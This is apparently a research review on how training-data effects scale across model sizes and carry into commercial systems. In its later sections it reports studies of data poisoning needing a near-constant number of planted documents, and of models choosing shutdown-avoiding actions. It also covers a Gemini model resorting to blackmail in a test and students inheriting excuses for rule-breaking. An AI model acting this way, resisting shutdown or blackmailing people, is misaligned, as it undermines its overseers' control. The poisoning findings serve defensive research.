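The tests so far compare whole recipes. Coalson, Bae and colleagues (2025), in *IF-GUIDE*, instead checked whether a small model can be used to find the particular tokens that make a larger model toxic. They used influence functions on four models, the smallest with 160 million parameters and the largest two with about 1 billion, to choose which tokens to penalise. They then retrained each model, penalising the tokens they had chosen using each of the others.

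Which model made the choice mattered little. Coalson and colleagues had each model complete a prompt 25 times and recorded the toxicity of the worst completion on a scale from 0 to 1. Using another model's choice changed the average score by at most 0.044, while the penalty itself changed it by more than 0.4. Larger proxies were not consistently better than smaller ones. Scoring a billion tokens took 145 hours with a Llama model of about 1 billion parameters, but 7.5 hours with the 160-million-parameter Pythia model and faster software.

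This is good evidence that the intervention still works after a small increase in model size. It does not show that the models had the same influence scores, because two different selections of toxic text could work equally well. Toxic language may also be an easy case, because a small model can learn to recognise insults. With a subtler behaviour, a model may need to have the behaviour itself to recognise the training text behind it.

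The side effects were less stable than the benefit. The table shows results for models that chose their own tokens.

| Model | Toxicity without the penalty | Toxicity with the penalty | Rise in perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 160 million | 0.557 | 0.101 | 4% |
| Pythia, 410 million | 0.571 | 0.135 | 5% |
| Pythia, 1 billion | 0.585 | 0.118 | 19% |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion | 0.584 | 0.127 | 29% |

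Someone who tested only the smallest model would have expected the penalty to do almost no harm. Coalson and colleagues suspect that it harmed the larger models more because a billion tokens was too little training data for them, and they expect the method to work better with the larger training sets of real systems. That is plausible but needs testing. A ladder study should measure any harm from a data change as well as its intended effect.

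They obtained a better balance between toxicity and perplexity in fine-tuning, where they used a 1-billion-parameter model to choose tokens for a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model already pretrained on a different corpus. Across the models they fine-tuned, toxicity fell by a factor of 3.0 to 4.9, and perplexity rose by no more than 0.5%.

### Results at 7 billion parameters and above

Most of these targets have about 1 billion parameters or fewer. Several projects in 2026 used larger targets, and two of them found or predicted that the ranking of the recipes reverses as models grow.

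Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, trained models of 15 million to 7 billion parameters to compare unfiltered web text with five filtered versions. The filters kept between 2% and 50% of a 670-million-token sample. The 15-million-parameter model showed no sign of ever doing better on the unfiltered text than on four of the five filtered versions. Models with at least 330 million parameters did better on the unfiltered text than on any filtered version, provided they trained on it for long enough. A developer with a large computing budget who had tested the filters only on the smallest model would have wrongly concluded that filtering was better.

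They then fitted a trend to the points where unfiltered text overtook text filtered with RefinedWeb. They used samples of up to 10 billion tokens and extrapolated to a web collection of 240 trillion. Two ways of fitting the trend both put that point near 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, about 2,000 times the 5 × 10²⁶ that they give as the best estimate for the largest pretraining runs. They expect filtering to remain important while computing is limited. Both fits were very close, but the extrapolation covers a 24,000-fold increase in the amount of text, and nobody can check it yet.

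*K2-Horizon* (2026) describes how the K2 Team at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence chose data for models of up to 32 billion parameters and beyond. The team trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on each of three mixtures: one with more web text, one with more mathematics and one with more example instructions and answers. It also fitted curves to predict test results at the planned sizes. The curves predicted that the mixture that did best at 1.5 billion parameters would be the worst of the three at 32 billion, and that the web-heavy mixture would do best on 11 of 13 tests at that size. The team adopted a version of the web-heavy mixture.

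Here, a fitted trend led the team to overturn the ranking from small models while developing a large one. They did not train the 32-billion-parameter model on all three mixtures, so the reversal remains a prediction. The finished model performed well, but a model trained on one of the other mixtures might have done better.

Other work above 7 billion parameters has similar gaps. Ai2 used the method from Chen and colleagues' *Olmix* in developing the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model, but the paper checks the proxies' rankings only against 1-billion-parameter models. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) report in *MergeMix* that a mixture chosen on an 8-billion-parameter model also worked on a 16-billion-parameter one, in a late stage of pretraining. Both are mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token (1.4 billion in both cases), so the difference in their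 effective size is smaller than the difference in their total parameters. A full test would require training several competing recipes at the larger size, which proxy models are meant to avoid.

The gap to the largest commercial models is much greater. The biggest models in *DataDecide* took about 7 × 10²⁰ operations to train. The largest pretraining runs use about 700,000 times as many, by the estimate Mohri and colleagues give. The *DataDecide* models, which range from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, span only about a 60,000-fold increase in compute, so applying the results to the largest models means extrapolating over a wider range than the study covered.

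## Why data effects change as models and datasets grow

Developers usually train larger models on more text. Changing either the model's size or the amount of text can alter what a document contributes, so a ranking from small models can be wrong for large ones even when the measurements contain little noise. Researchers have evidence for several mechanisms, but most of it comes from models far smaller than the largest commercial ones.

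### From shared words to shared themes

Grosse and colleagues searched for influential training passages in four models, with about 810 million, 6.4 billion, 22 billion and 52 billion parameters. One of their queries was an answer in which an AI assistant refused to consent to being shut down. For the 810-million-parameter model, the 20 most influential passages all shared short strings of words with this answer but had little to do with its subject. One discussed a governing coalition that had "no right to continue existing". For the 52-billion-parameter model, the most influential passage came from a science fiction story in which a ship's computer pleads with the crew to stay. The second-ranked passage described a man close to dying of thirst in a desert.

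The same shift appeared with other queries. For a spoof account of Justin Bieber's achievements as prime minister of Canada, the smallest model's top 50 passages all contained keywords from the query, such as the band name Nickelback, while the largest model's top 50 included political satire, fake news articles and parodies of public figures. For a word problem about selling clips, the smallest model's example was a legal text about the clips on a lift, while the largest model's example worked through similar arithmetic.

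The researchers also tested influence across languages. They took the ten English passages with the most influence on each of two English queries, then translated the queries into Korean and Turkish. The English passages had almost no influence on the translated queries in the smallest model, but this influence grew with model size. Removing English text on a subject might therefore change a large model's Korean answers but not a small model's.

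Some patterns were the same at every size. For simple factual queries, the top 100 passages often contained the information needed to complete the answer, even for the smallest model. For English-to-Mandarin translation, the same passages were far more influential when the English came first than when the Mandarin did.

Chang and colleagues found that, for facts, the influence ranking moved closer to a word-matching search as models grew. The two results are compatible, though they seem opposite, because a passage that states a fact nearly always contains the names in the question, whereas a passage about wanting to survive may share no words with an answer about being shut down.

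The comparison calls for caution. Grosse and colleagues set aside passages whose influence came from only a handful of tokens because these often looked irrelevant, but they don't know whether that influence was real or an error. For some queries, the example they printed for the largest model ranked second, third or fourth. They checked their estimates against a more exact calculation in language models of only 810 million parameters. But less accurate estimates in the larger models would probably have made the passages look less relevant, so such errors don't easily explain the trend.

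A bigger problem is that many of the answers came from the larger assistant. An 810-million-parameter model would rarely write such answers itself, so its scores partly measure what would make an unnatural answer slightly more likely. The large changes between the four sizes also led Grosse and colleagues to doubt that their conclusions applied to the assistant.

### Procedures that serve many questions

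Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, studied two models from the commercial developer Cohere, with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters. Both were pretrained on the same data, which makes them easier to compare. For each model, the researchers used EK-FAC to score 5 million pretraining documents against 40 factual and 40 mathematical questions. The mathematical questions included simple arithmetic and finding the slope of a line between two points.

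A document that influenced one slope question usually had a similar influence on other slope questions with different numbers. Most factual questions showed no such overlap. The researchers conclude that the models had learned procedures from these documents rather than looking up stored answers.

The larger model seemed to draw on fewer, more widely useful explanations. Documents showing how to calculate a slope, in code or in mathematics, appeared in the smaller model's top 100 for 16 of the 20 slope questions, and in the larger model's for all 20. The smaller model's lists contained 18 different documents of this kind, which each appeared about twice on average (38 appearances in total). The larger model's lists contained only 8, which each appeared about six times (51 in total). These 20 questions are a small sample, and all are of one type.

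Individual documents also mattered less for reasoning than for facts, relative to the amount of information in the answer. This difference was larger in the 35-billion-parameter model, even on questions that both models answered. If the estimates are right, removing one worked example would usually affect a model's arithmetic less than removing one encyclopedia entry would affect its knowledge of a fact, especially in the larger model.

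Ruis and colleagues found the answer to a factual question among the 500 most influential documents for 55% of questions in the smaller model and 30% in the larger one. Model size probably didn't cause this drop. They had given the larger model more obscure questions, such as the year the Beinecke Library opened, and they expect this to explain the difference.

Their sample held about 2.5 billion tokens, a small part of the pretraining text, so the models might have relied on rare documents outside it. The researchers think this unlikely because the sample contained the answers to many of the arithmetic steps, but the documents with those answers did not rank highly. Control questions that looked similar but needed no reasoning mostly did not show the overlap between questions. Still, two models are too few to establish a trend, and the analysis left out the fine-tuning data, even though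 fine-tuned versions of the models wrote the answers being analyzed.

### Harder examples for larger models

A small model may be unable to use text that would help a larger one. *Capacity-Dependent Effects of Data Selection for Reasoning* (Dang, Just and Jia, 2026) tested this by fine-tuning models on mathematics problems. Two large "teacher" models wrote answers to each problem. For each smaller "student" model, the researchers built one training set from the answers the student already assigned the highest probability and another from those it assigned the lowest. They trained the student on each set and compared the results on ten tests.

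After one pass through the data, the likely answers gave better results on almost every test at every size. After five passes, the outcome depended on the student. The last column of the table shows the average difference across the ten tests.

| Student's parameters | Tests where likely answers won | Tests where unlikely answers won | Ties | Average lead of likely answers, points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
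| 1.5 billion | 9 | 0 | 1 | 7.8 |
| 3 billion | 10 | 0 | 0 | 6.6 |
| 4 billion | 6 | 3 | 1 | 2.5 |
| 7 billion | 3 | 6 | 1 | −1.0 |
| 8 billion | 1 | 9 | 0 | −1.5 |

A developer who had tested only the 1.5-billion-parameter student would have chosen the wrong answers for the 8-billion-parameter one. Testing several sizes would have given some warning, since the lead was shrinking before it reversed.

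Dang and colleagues suggest that unlikely answers contain more that is new to the student, but that a small student cannot absorb it. After training on such answers, the smallest student tended to repeat the question or get stuck in a loop. Their mathematical account uses a linear classifier as a student that learns from a linear teacher. If the student starts with parameters w₀ and the teacher has parameters w*, training takes the student to

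ŵ = w₀ + P(w* − w₀)

where P keeps only the part of the gap between them that the data reveal and the student can represent. Data that reveal more of the gap are of no use to a student that cannot represent it. This makes the idea precise, but it is a proof about linear classifiers and only an analogy for language models.

The experiment does not isolate the effect of model size. The 3-billion-parameter student had already had instruction training, the 7-billion-parameter one specialized in mathematics, and the 4- and 8-billion-parameter ones belonged to a newer family. The best evidence on size is the comparison within that newer family, where the smaller model did better with likely answers on most tests and the larger one with unlikely answers. The margins at the top are also small. On the test from the AIME, a school mathematics competition, the 8-billion-parameter model's advantage of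 3.3 points amounts to one question out of 30. Each score is the best of 20 checkpoints, which makes chance more likely to decide a close result.

### Facts too rare for a small model

Gu and colleagues found a threshold in model size as well as in a source's share of the training text. When they kept the share of invented biographies fixed and trained models of 14 million to 410 million parameters, accuracy stayed near zero up to a certain size and then rose quickly above 60%. Smaller models could learn the biographies when they made up a larger share of the text.

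Their explanation, that limited capacity goes wherever it lowers the loss most, can be put in a formula. Suppose the lowest loss on web text that a model of capacity M can reach is

C + A / M^α

where C, A and α are constants. Spending a little more capacity on web text then lowers the loss at a rate of αA / M^(α+1), which falls as M grows because a larger model has already learned the most useful patterns. Spending it on a fact lowers the loss at a rate equal to f, the fact's frequency in the corpus. If web text makes up nearly all of the corpus, a model trained to the lowest possible loss will learn the fact only when

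f > αA / M^(α+1)

The researchers tested this by mixing 10,000 biographies into web text at widely varying frequencies. The lowest frequency at which models learned a biography was inversely proportional to model size raised to the power of 1.15, close to the predicted exponent of 1.28. At the measured exponent, a model with ten times as many parameters can learn facts that are about 14 times rarer.

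The theory also explains why a model can learn more from fewer biographies. A 410-million-parameter model learned almost nothing from 1.28 million biographies. When the researchers removed half of them but kept the total amount of biographical text the same, accuracy rose to 37%, because each remaining person appeared twice as often and so passed the threshold.

Deleting every document about a rare fact from the training data may therefore have no effect on a small model, which never learned the fact, and a large effect on a bigger one. If a ladder stops below the threshold, the measured effect would be zero at every model size, with no trend to extrapolate. Researchers could use the formula to estimate the threshold, but they would first have to know that the fact belongs to a group that follows the formula.

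The evidence is weaker for natural text. Gu and colleagues tested Llama 2, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2 models on questions about real facts. They used Wikipedia page views as a rough measure of how often each fact appears online. The popularity a fact needed for a model to learn it again fell roughly as a power of model size, but the rate differed between model families. They also point out that a real source mixes easy and difficult material. Different facts would then pass their thresholds at different model sizes, so the effect of the whole source could grow smoothly.

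### Single examples in larger datasets

More training data can weaken the effect of each example. Dai and Gifford (2026) call this attribution decay in *Outputs of generative diffusion models are often unattributable*. They studied diffusion models, which generate images by gradually removing noise, and measured how much a generated image changes when one training image is missing.

To avoid retraining the generator once for each image left out, the researchers used an ensemble, which averages the outputs of several separately trained models. They used each image to train a different combination of these models. With four models and two per image, there are six combinations. If the first image is the only one used to train both A and B, switching off those two models removes all its influence, while every other image has still helped to train C or D. With 20 models and ten per image, 184,756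 images could each have a different combination.

Dai and Gifford measured how much each generated image changed when they removed each training image in turn, keeping the prompt and the random noise the same. They call the largest change the counterfactual radius. Across 24 ensembles trained on between 256 and 162,770 images, the average radius fell as a power of the number of training images. The fitted curve explained 85% of the variation when they compared pixels and 59% when they compared the images' meaning. A larger dataset has more images to remove, and therefore more chances of finding a large effect, so the definition of the radius does not by itself produce this fall.

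The effect also declined when the researchers removed all the images of one person or all the works of one artist. To check that the decline did not come only from removing a smaller fraction of the data, they divided datasets of different sizes into 96 groups and removed one group at a time. The radius still fell as the datasets grew. They also repeated the experiment by direct retraining, using 1,282 ordinary diffusion models, and again found a decline. That check covered only datasets of 256 and 1,024 handwritten digits, so most of the evidence depends on ensembles. An average over an ensemble's components may be less sensitive to any one image than a single large model.

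Dai and Gifford conclude that tracing a generated image to one training image, person or artist is practically impossible for current commercial generators, which may have learned from a billion images. This conclusion extrapolates the trend to datasets several thousand times larger than their largest. They note that such generators occasionally produce near-copies of training images, which would be exceptions.

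Their conclusion applies to individual examples, not groups. They suggest that attribution decays because many examples carry the same information, so the rest make up for any one that is missing. A thousand landscape painters could therefore have a large combined effect on an image generator, even if removing any one of them changed nothing. A court or payment scheme that relied only on leave-one-out effects would credit none of the painters.

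According to MIT's *When AI art has no author* (2026), it is not yet known whether the same decay occurs in language models. Dai and Gifford expect it in other kinds of model because the repetition is in the data. In related work on text, Grosse and colleagues estimated that the most influential 1% of passages accounted for 12% to 52% of the total positive influence in a 22-billion-parameter model, depending on the query. Their estimate is for one training set, so it cannot show how influence changes as the data grow.

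The Hubble experiment comes closer. Its larger model memorised less from the same number of copies when the corpus was larger, which is a form of dilution. However, the experiment used only two corpus sizes and tested inserted passages, so it does not show how the effect of removing an ordinary document changes as the corpus grows.

### When filtered text runs out

A filter that helps a small model can hurt a large one, because the large model has to repeat the filtered text many times. Suppose a filter keeps the best 100 billion tokens from a trillion tokens of web text. A small model trained on 50 billion tokens never has to repeat any of the filtered text. A large model trained on 2 trillion tokens would make 20 passes through the filtered text, but only two through the unfiltered text. By the twentieth pass, the model already predicts the filtered text well, but it could still learn from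 the poorer text that the filter removed.

Matlin and colleagues summarise several studies that compared filtered and unfiltered training text in models of up to 9 billion parameters. Unfiltered text began to give better results than filtered text once repeating the filtered text stopped helping. The reversal that Mohri and colleagues found between small and large models is one example. Stricter filtering would not necessarily prevent such a reversal, because it leaves less text and so forces more repetition.

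Repeating training data sometimes helps. Gu and colleagues improved learning by discarding some biographies and repeating the rest, which worked because their model had not yet seen each person often enough. Whether another repetition helps depends on how much the model has already learned from the passage, and a larger model usually learns more from each repetition.

Some kinds of text also run short sooner than others. Mohri and colleagues estimate that even today's largest training runs are too small for unfiltered web text to outperform filtered text overall, but text in a language with little written material, or in a specialised science, can be used up in a much smaller run. A small-model study of such text therefore needs to repeat it as many times as the target model's training run does.

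### Which passages a larger model memorises

In *Emergent and Predictable Memorization in Large Language Models*, Biderman, Prashanth and colleagues (2023) tested whether small models can be used to predict which passages a 12-billion-parameter model will memorise. They used Pythia models, which had all seen the same text in the same order. They gave each model the first 32 tokens of a passage and counted the passage as memorised if the model reproduced the next 32 exactly.

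In the table, precision is the share of a small model's memorised passages that the target also memorised. Recall is the share of the target's memorised passages that the small model also memorised. The second column is an estimate based on the number of parameters.

| Proxy's parameters | Training compute relative to the target | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 million | 0.6% | 95.6% | 19.7% |
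| 410 million | 3% | 94.0% | 40.1% |
| 1.4 billion | 12% | 92.6% | 55.4% |
| 6.9 billion | 58% | 88.4% | 79.5% |

If a small model has memorised someone's address, the larger model almost certainly has too, but the larger model may also have memorised addresses that the small one has not. Even the 6.9-billion-parameter model had not memorised a fifth of the passages that the larger target model had. Biderman and colleagues therefore advise against using smaller models to predict what a larger one will memorise, because the serious mistake is to train a large model in the belief that it will not memorise private data.

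Inspecting the large model partway through training was no better. After about 58% of its training, the 12-billion-parameter model had memorised 71% of the passages it would have memorised by the end. This figure is not strictly comparable with the 79.5% in the table, because the test covered only text from the early part of training, but it gives no reason to prefer a partly trained model.

The high precision and low recall are consistent with a capacity threshold. A larger model can store most of what a smaller one stores, along with rarer or less predictable passages. The test may also make small models look less informative than they are, because a passage counts as not memorised even if the model gets 31 of its 32 tokens right. Partial matches, or the probability the model gives the whole passage, might be better predictors.

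Later work has made more progress with fine-tuning. *Predicting Memorization Before Fine-Tuning Language Models* (2026) describes a classifier trained on a record of what one fine-tuning run memorised. The classifier could predict what new runs would memorise from data outside its training set. Removing the passages it rated most likely to be memorised greatly reduced memorisation, with almost no loss of ability. This helps developers who fine-tune models often, but the paper still describes memorisation in pretraining as hard to forecast from smaller models.

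### An effect that held across sizes

Poisoning means planting documents in a training set to give the model a hidden behaviour. Earlier researchers generally assumed that an attacker controlled some percentage of the text, so a larger corpus would require more planted documents. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, pretrained models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters on 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. They found that a nearly constant number of planted documents was enough across the whole range, and they saw the same pattern in fine-tuning.

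The largest corpus was 43 times the size of the smallest, so the share of the text needed to plant the behaviour fell by about the same factor. Dilution had little effect. A plausible reason is that nothing else in the corpus teaches or contradicts the planted behaviour, whereas most documents have many near-equivalents that can take their place.

The result also conflicts less with the thresholds of Gu and colleagues than it first appears to. In their experiment, the necessary share of mentions in the training text fell in inverse proportion to the 1.15th power of model size. If the amount of text grows in proportion to the number of parameters, the necessary number of mentions falls only in inverse proportion to the 0.15th power. Between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, the number falls by a little over a third, while the share falls by more than 95%. Learning biographies and learning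 a hidden behaviour are different tasks, so the agreement may be a coincidence, but the comparison shows that the same effect can look stable or unstable depending on whether it is measured as a count or a share.

Souly and colleagues studied one family of behaviours in models of up to 13 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. Within that range, the number of planted documents needed to produce the behaviour barely changed, so reporting only percentages would have made larger models seem far more sensitive to planted text. A ladder study of rare text should therefore vary the number of documents and their share of the corpus separately.

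## How commercial systems differ from research models besides size

An effect of training data can hold at every model size tested, as the number of planted documents nearly did for Souly and colleagues, and still not hold in a commercial product. The models in such tests are research models, usually pretrained on one known corpus and tested soon afterwards. A company pretrains its model on unpublished text, puts it through long post-training, and sells it inside a larger system whose instructions and filters users mostly cannot see. Any of these differences could weaken, strengthen or reverse the effect.

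### An unknown corpus, partly written by other models

A document has less influence on a model when other documents repeat its content, and outsiders cannot count the repeats in a production model's corpus. The rest of the training data can also change a document's influence in less obvious ways. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found in *Diluting Poisoned Fine-Tuning Data Can Strengthen Its Effect* that the same examples can have little effect in one training set and a large effect in another.

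Other models generate some of the training text. Anthropic lists such text among its sources, and even the fully open Olmo 3 was trained on example answers generated by QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1. An attribution method might trace one of Olmo 3's habits to one of these answers, but the answer shows that habit because of how the model that generated it was trained. Neither QwQ-32B nor DeepSeek R1 is fully open, so researchers can't trace the habit any further.

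### Whether pretraining effects survive post-training

Grosse and colleagues scored pretrained models and doubted that their conclusions held for the assistant that users talk to. To test this kind of doubt, researchers can pretrain models on different corpora, give them all the same post-training, and compare the effect before and after:

effect before = f(P) − f(P′)

effect after = f(P, then Q) − f(P′, then Q)

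Here P and P′ are the two pretraining corpora and Q is the post-training data.

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, ran this experiment on text about AI. They pretrained four models of 6.9 billion parameters on about 550 billion tokens each. One read ordinary web text, and another read the same text with most discussion of AI filtered out. The other two read ordinary text with about 1% invented documents added, which showed AI systems in high-stakes situations behaving badly for one model and well for the other.

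The researchers then gave the models 4,174 scenarios, each with two possible actions. One action was misaligned, meaning it served the AI's own ends against its developers' wishes, for example by avoiding shutdown. The invented documents covered situations like those in 2,671 scenarios. The researchers held back the other 1,503 to test whether the effect spread to situations the documents didn't cover. The table gives the share of misaligned choices before post-training.

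| Pretraining text | Scenarios the documents covered | Scenarios held back |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI filtered out | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

All four models then went through the same post-training, on 2.15 million example conversations and 270,000 pairs of answers, one better and one worse. On the covered scenarios, with an added instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model pretrained on ordinary text chose the misaligned action 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model whose pretraining included text about well-behaved AI. The gap had narrowed from 36 points to 25, though part of the change may come from the added instruction.

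Pretraining on documents about badly behaved AI raised misalignment by 6 points on the covered scenarios. After post-training, however, the model pretrained on these documents was less misaligned than the one pretrained on ordinary text, with or without the instruction. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to a lot of bad behaviour makes it easier to train a model out of it. Measuring only the pretrained models would have given the wrong direction for the effect in the finished assistant. The reversal did not always occur, since the researchers also found ways of adding such documents that left a lasting increase in misalignment.

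This is good evidence that a large change to pretraining text can outlast post-training. However, the error bars measure variation across question wordings, not across repeated training runs, so chance differences between the four models could account for some of the smaller gaps. Choosing between two printed actions is also easier to measure than an assistant's behavior over a long task. And the post-training did not include reinforcement learning, which commercial developers use heavily.

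*The Magic Correlations* (2026) measures how well a model's confidence matches its performance before and after fine-tuning on example answers. Across nine mixtures of pretraining text, the correlation between the match before and after fine-tuning on commonsense questions was 0.73 for models with 240 million parameters and 0.54 for models with 1 billion. On questions about whether one sentence follows from another, the correlation was about −0.4 at both sizes, so mixtures that looked better before fine-tuning tended to look worse afterwards. With only nine mixtures, a correlation must be above about 0.67 or below about −0.67 to pass the usual 5% significance test, and only the 0.73 result does.

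Reinforcement learning also complicates attribution because the model writes much of the training text during the run. It generates answers, a grader scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Removing a pretraining document may change which answers the model tries, and therefore what it later learns from. An influence score computed on the pretrained model does not include this effect.

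There is reason to expect some pretraining effects to survive post-training. *The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026) cites two studies from 2025 in which removing pretrained behaviours through post-training was harder than the reverse. It also cites work showing that reinforcement learning on a model's own answers favours solutions close to its existing behaviour. This would tend to preserve behaviours from pretraining, except where the grader penalises them.

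### Traits inherited from a teacher model

In distillation, developers train one model, the student, on answers written by another, the teacher. The student can pick up the teacher's habits as well as its skills, and the training documents that cause this may look harmless.

Google DeepMind found three traits in Gemini 3 Flash, a commercial model, that some other models lacked. After training on example answers, the model expressed distress when users repeatedly told it that it was wrong, doubted that the year was 2026, and resorted to blackmail in a contrived test scenario. Filtering out the examples that showed these traits worked surprisingly poorly.

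To find the cause, the team trained the pretrained version of Gemini 3 Flash on 10,000 prompts from Olmo 3's training set, changing only the source of the answers. The student model still doubted the date and blackmailed when Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the answers, but mostly did neither when trained on the original answers from Olmo 3's training set. When Kimi K2.5 or GLM 5.1 wrote the answers, the student's scores roughly followed those of its teacher. Distress fell when the prompts changed, and the choice of teacher had little effect on it.

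The team then looked for the prompts responsible. For 734 of the 10,000 prompts, one of the two models' answers mentioned a date. Using Gemini's answers to these prompts and Olmo 3's to the rest made the student doubt the date, and swapping the two removed the doubt. Deleting the 734 prompts and keeping Gemini's answers to the rest had almost no effect. The team found the same pattern for blackmail with 540 prompts that involved role-play.

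Removal therefore had almost no effect and replacement had a large one, for the same prompts in the same model. The remaining Gemini answers probably show enough of the same character to make up for the missing ones, although the team could not tell whether the student was inferring a whole persona or generalising from mild examples. Luo and colleagues had found something similar in smaller models, where rewriting the selected answers changed behaviour but deleting them did not. An attribution method that estimates the effect of removing a few documents would have given the Gemini developers little help.

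In *GhostBusters* (November 2026), Rosser, Rajamanoharan and Nanda tried to find such documents in a setting where the right answer was known. They used an existing collection of ordinary questions, with answers written by a teacher model that had been instructed to like a particular subject. Filters had removed every obvious reference to the subject, yet student models trained on the answers came to favour it. The researchers also had answers to the same questions written without the instruction.

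Barlark's *Researchers Find the Ghost, Admit It Only Haunts the Lab* (2026), an AI-written summary of the researchers' post, reports that the four subjects were Ronald Reagan, Catholicism, Stalin and the United Kingdom. There were 4,000 slanted answers, each paired with a clean counterpart, and Gemma 3 12B was both teacher and student. The GradDiff method was not given the subject, but it produced labels that pointed to it, such as British spelling and devotional language. In another test, each method chose 1% of the slanted answers, and the researchers replaced these with their clean counterparts and retrained the student.

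| Who chose the 1% to replace | How often the student mentioned the subject |
|---|---|
| Nothing replaced | 63% |
| Random choice | 61% |
| A language model acting as judge | 54% |
| MAGIC | 37% |
| SwapMagic, the researchers' new method | 31% |

The judge did little better than chance because the slant was hard to see in any single answer. The two methods that follow the training run did far better, so the cause was in the data and could be found using gradients. But the task was unusually easy for these methods because every slanted answer had a clean counterpart. Barlark reports that the researchers call the task unrealistically favourable and that their first attempts in more realistic settings failed. The methods were also slow and expensive to run.

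Other experiments suggest that student models often inherit their teacher's behavior, but not always. In *Motivated reasoning can transfer through supervised distillation*, Koghuashvili (2026) trained three open-weight models on the answers of a teacher that made up excuses for breaking rules, and the students learned to do the same. This could happen even when the training questions had no rule to break. In *What a Distilled Model Inherits From Its Teacher*, Yu, Mamidanna and Gorlla (2026) distilled financial reasoning from DeepSeek V4 Flash. This teacher was 45 points more censored on questions sensitive in China than on matched controls, but its students were no more censored than the model they started from. All three researchers work for CTGT, which sells models of this kind, and financial questions may rarely trigger censorship. Rosser and colleagues mention another experiment in which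 political censorship did pass from teacher to student.

### Instructions, tools and changing versions

Even if researchers knew how a company had trained its model, they would still have to separate the model from the product around it. Michaelov and colleagues divide the difficulties into three.

One difficulty with commercial systems has been called the versioning problem. A result about a model is useful only if the same name still refers to the same model later. OpenAI, for instance, offered three dated versions of GPT-4o at once, and the default could change. Between March and June 2023, the scores of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on a test of recognising prime numbers moved by as much as 60%. OpenAI has since withdrawn both of those GPT-3.5 versions, so nobody can repeat the test on them. Some products also adjust to each user's past conversations, so two people may get different behaviour on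 the same day.

Outsiders cannot tell which part of a commercial product caused a behaviour (the credit assignment problem). A chat service may add hidden instructions, called a system prompt, before the user's message. It may also search the web, use a calculator for sums, or filter the answer. Companies also rarely disclose the rule their service uses to choose among the probable next tokens. If a service with web search correctly gives the moon's diameter, the page it just found may explain the answer better than anything in its training data. Instructions can also change behaviour. In the experiment by Tice and colleagues, telling the models to be helpful, honest and harmless lowered misalignment further without any change to the data.

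Finally, a closed product returns little besides text, while many measurements require the probability of an answer that the model did not give. Asking the model for that probability doesn't help, because the number it writes may not match the one it computed. The missing probabilities matter when the effect of the training data is small. In one Hubble model, for example, memorisation appeared in the loss well before the model reproduced the text exactly, so someone reading only the output would have missed it at first.

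Michaelov and colleagues work out which conclusions remain possible.

| Aim of the research | Closed model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Show that a behaviour can occur | Yes | Yes |
| Get a solution that others can check, such as a proof | Yes | Yes |
| Measure how a model behaves | Only with stable versions | Yes |
| Compare models | Only if the company also lets researchers isolate the model | Yes |
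| Explain behaviour from outputs | Only if it also supplies the missing information | Yes |
| Explain behaviour from the model's internal workings | No | Sometimes; may need training data or code |

In practice, the conditions in the middle column are not met. Michaelov and colleagues knew of no company that let users fix an exact version and promised to keep it available. They make an exception for research on a product as people use it. A study of a chatbot's harms should test the chatbot with its hidden instructions, because that is what the public uses. But such a study cannot show whether the harm comes from the training data.

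### A test case: why an assistant refuses

The claim that an assistant refuses because of its pretraining data means that a model with different pretraining text, but the same post-training and surrounding software, would refuse less. A user who sees a refusal in a chat window cannot make that comparison. The refusal might also come from a filter outside the model or a line in the system prompt, and the company might change either at any time.

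A researcher can run an open-weight model without the surrounding software and check whether it still refuses requests. If the developer has also released the pretrained version, the researcher can see how much post-training changed the refusals. But varying the pretraining text requires pretraining the model again.

In an unusually direct test, Google DeepMind took the pretrained versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash, trained them only on Gemini's example answers, and compared them with the commercial versions, which had gone through all the later training stages. The two kinds of model were similar in how often they refused harmless requests that looked harmful and how often they complied with harmful ones. They also behaved similarly in tests of cheating and ethical dilemmas. The team had not expected this, and does not claim that it holds for other companies' models or for future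 versions of Gemini.

The result counts against one rival explanation, that reinforcement learning made Gemini refuse. But reinforcement learning may still have had an indirect effect, if a teacher model acquired its habits that way and passed them on in the example answers. The comparison also doesn't separate the effects of pretraining from those of the example answers. Separating them would take four models, one for each combination of two pretraining corpora and two sets of example answers.

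Such an experiment might not identify a single cause. Suppose a model refuses 90% of dangerous requests when trained on the usual pretraining text and the usual post-training examples, but 5% when either is changed. Changing either one alone lowers the refusal rate by 85 percentage points, so it would be correct to say that the model refuses because of its pretraining, and also correct to say that it refuses because of its post-training.

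For refusals, the examples probably matter a great deal. The Olmo 3 examples that Tice and colleagues used include 150,000 about safety, aimed mostly at misuse such as requests for dangerous information. Pretraining may matter more for how long the refusals last. *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) sets up a test of this by giving models different final stretches of pretraining, teaching them to refuse with the same examples, and comparing how much their refusals weaken under later training.

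The claim is unproven for any commercial assistant. If it means that pretraining alone is responsible, it is probably wrong for an assistant trained like Olmo 3.

### Effects that probably carry over

Despite these differences, commercial and research models both learn by predicting the next token, and much of their training text comes from the same public web. A commercial model's architecture is probably related to that of open models, though companies often keep the details secret. A data effect that depends mainly on these shared features should appear in both commercial and research models.

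The best evidence concerns fine-tuning, because some companies let outsiders fine-tune their models. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) observed the same kind of hidden trait transfer in open models and in OpenAI's GPT-4.1. Together with the Gemini results, this makes it likely that distillation generally risks passing a teacher model's traits to its student. It is much harder to predict which traits will pass on, as the conflicting results on censorship show.

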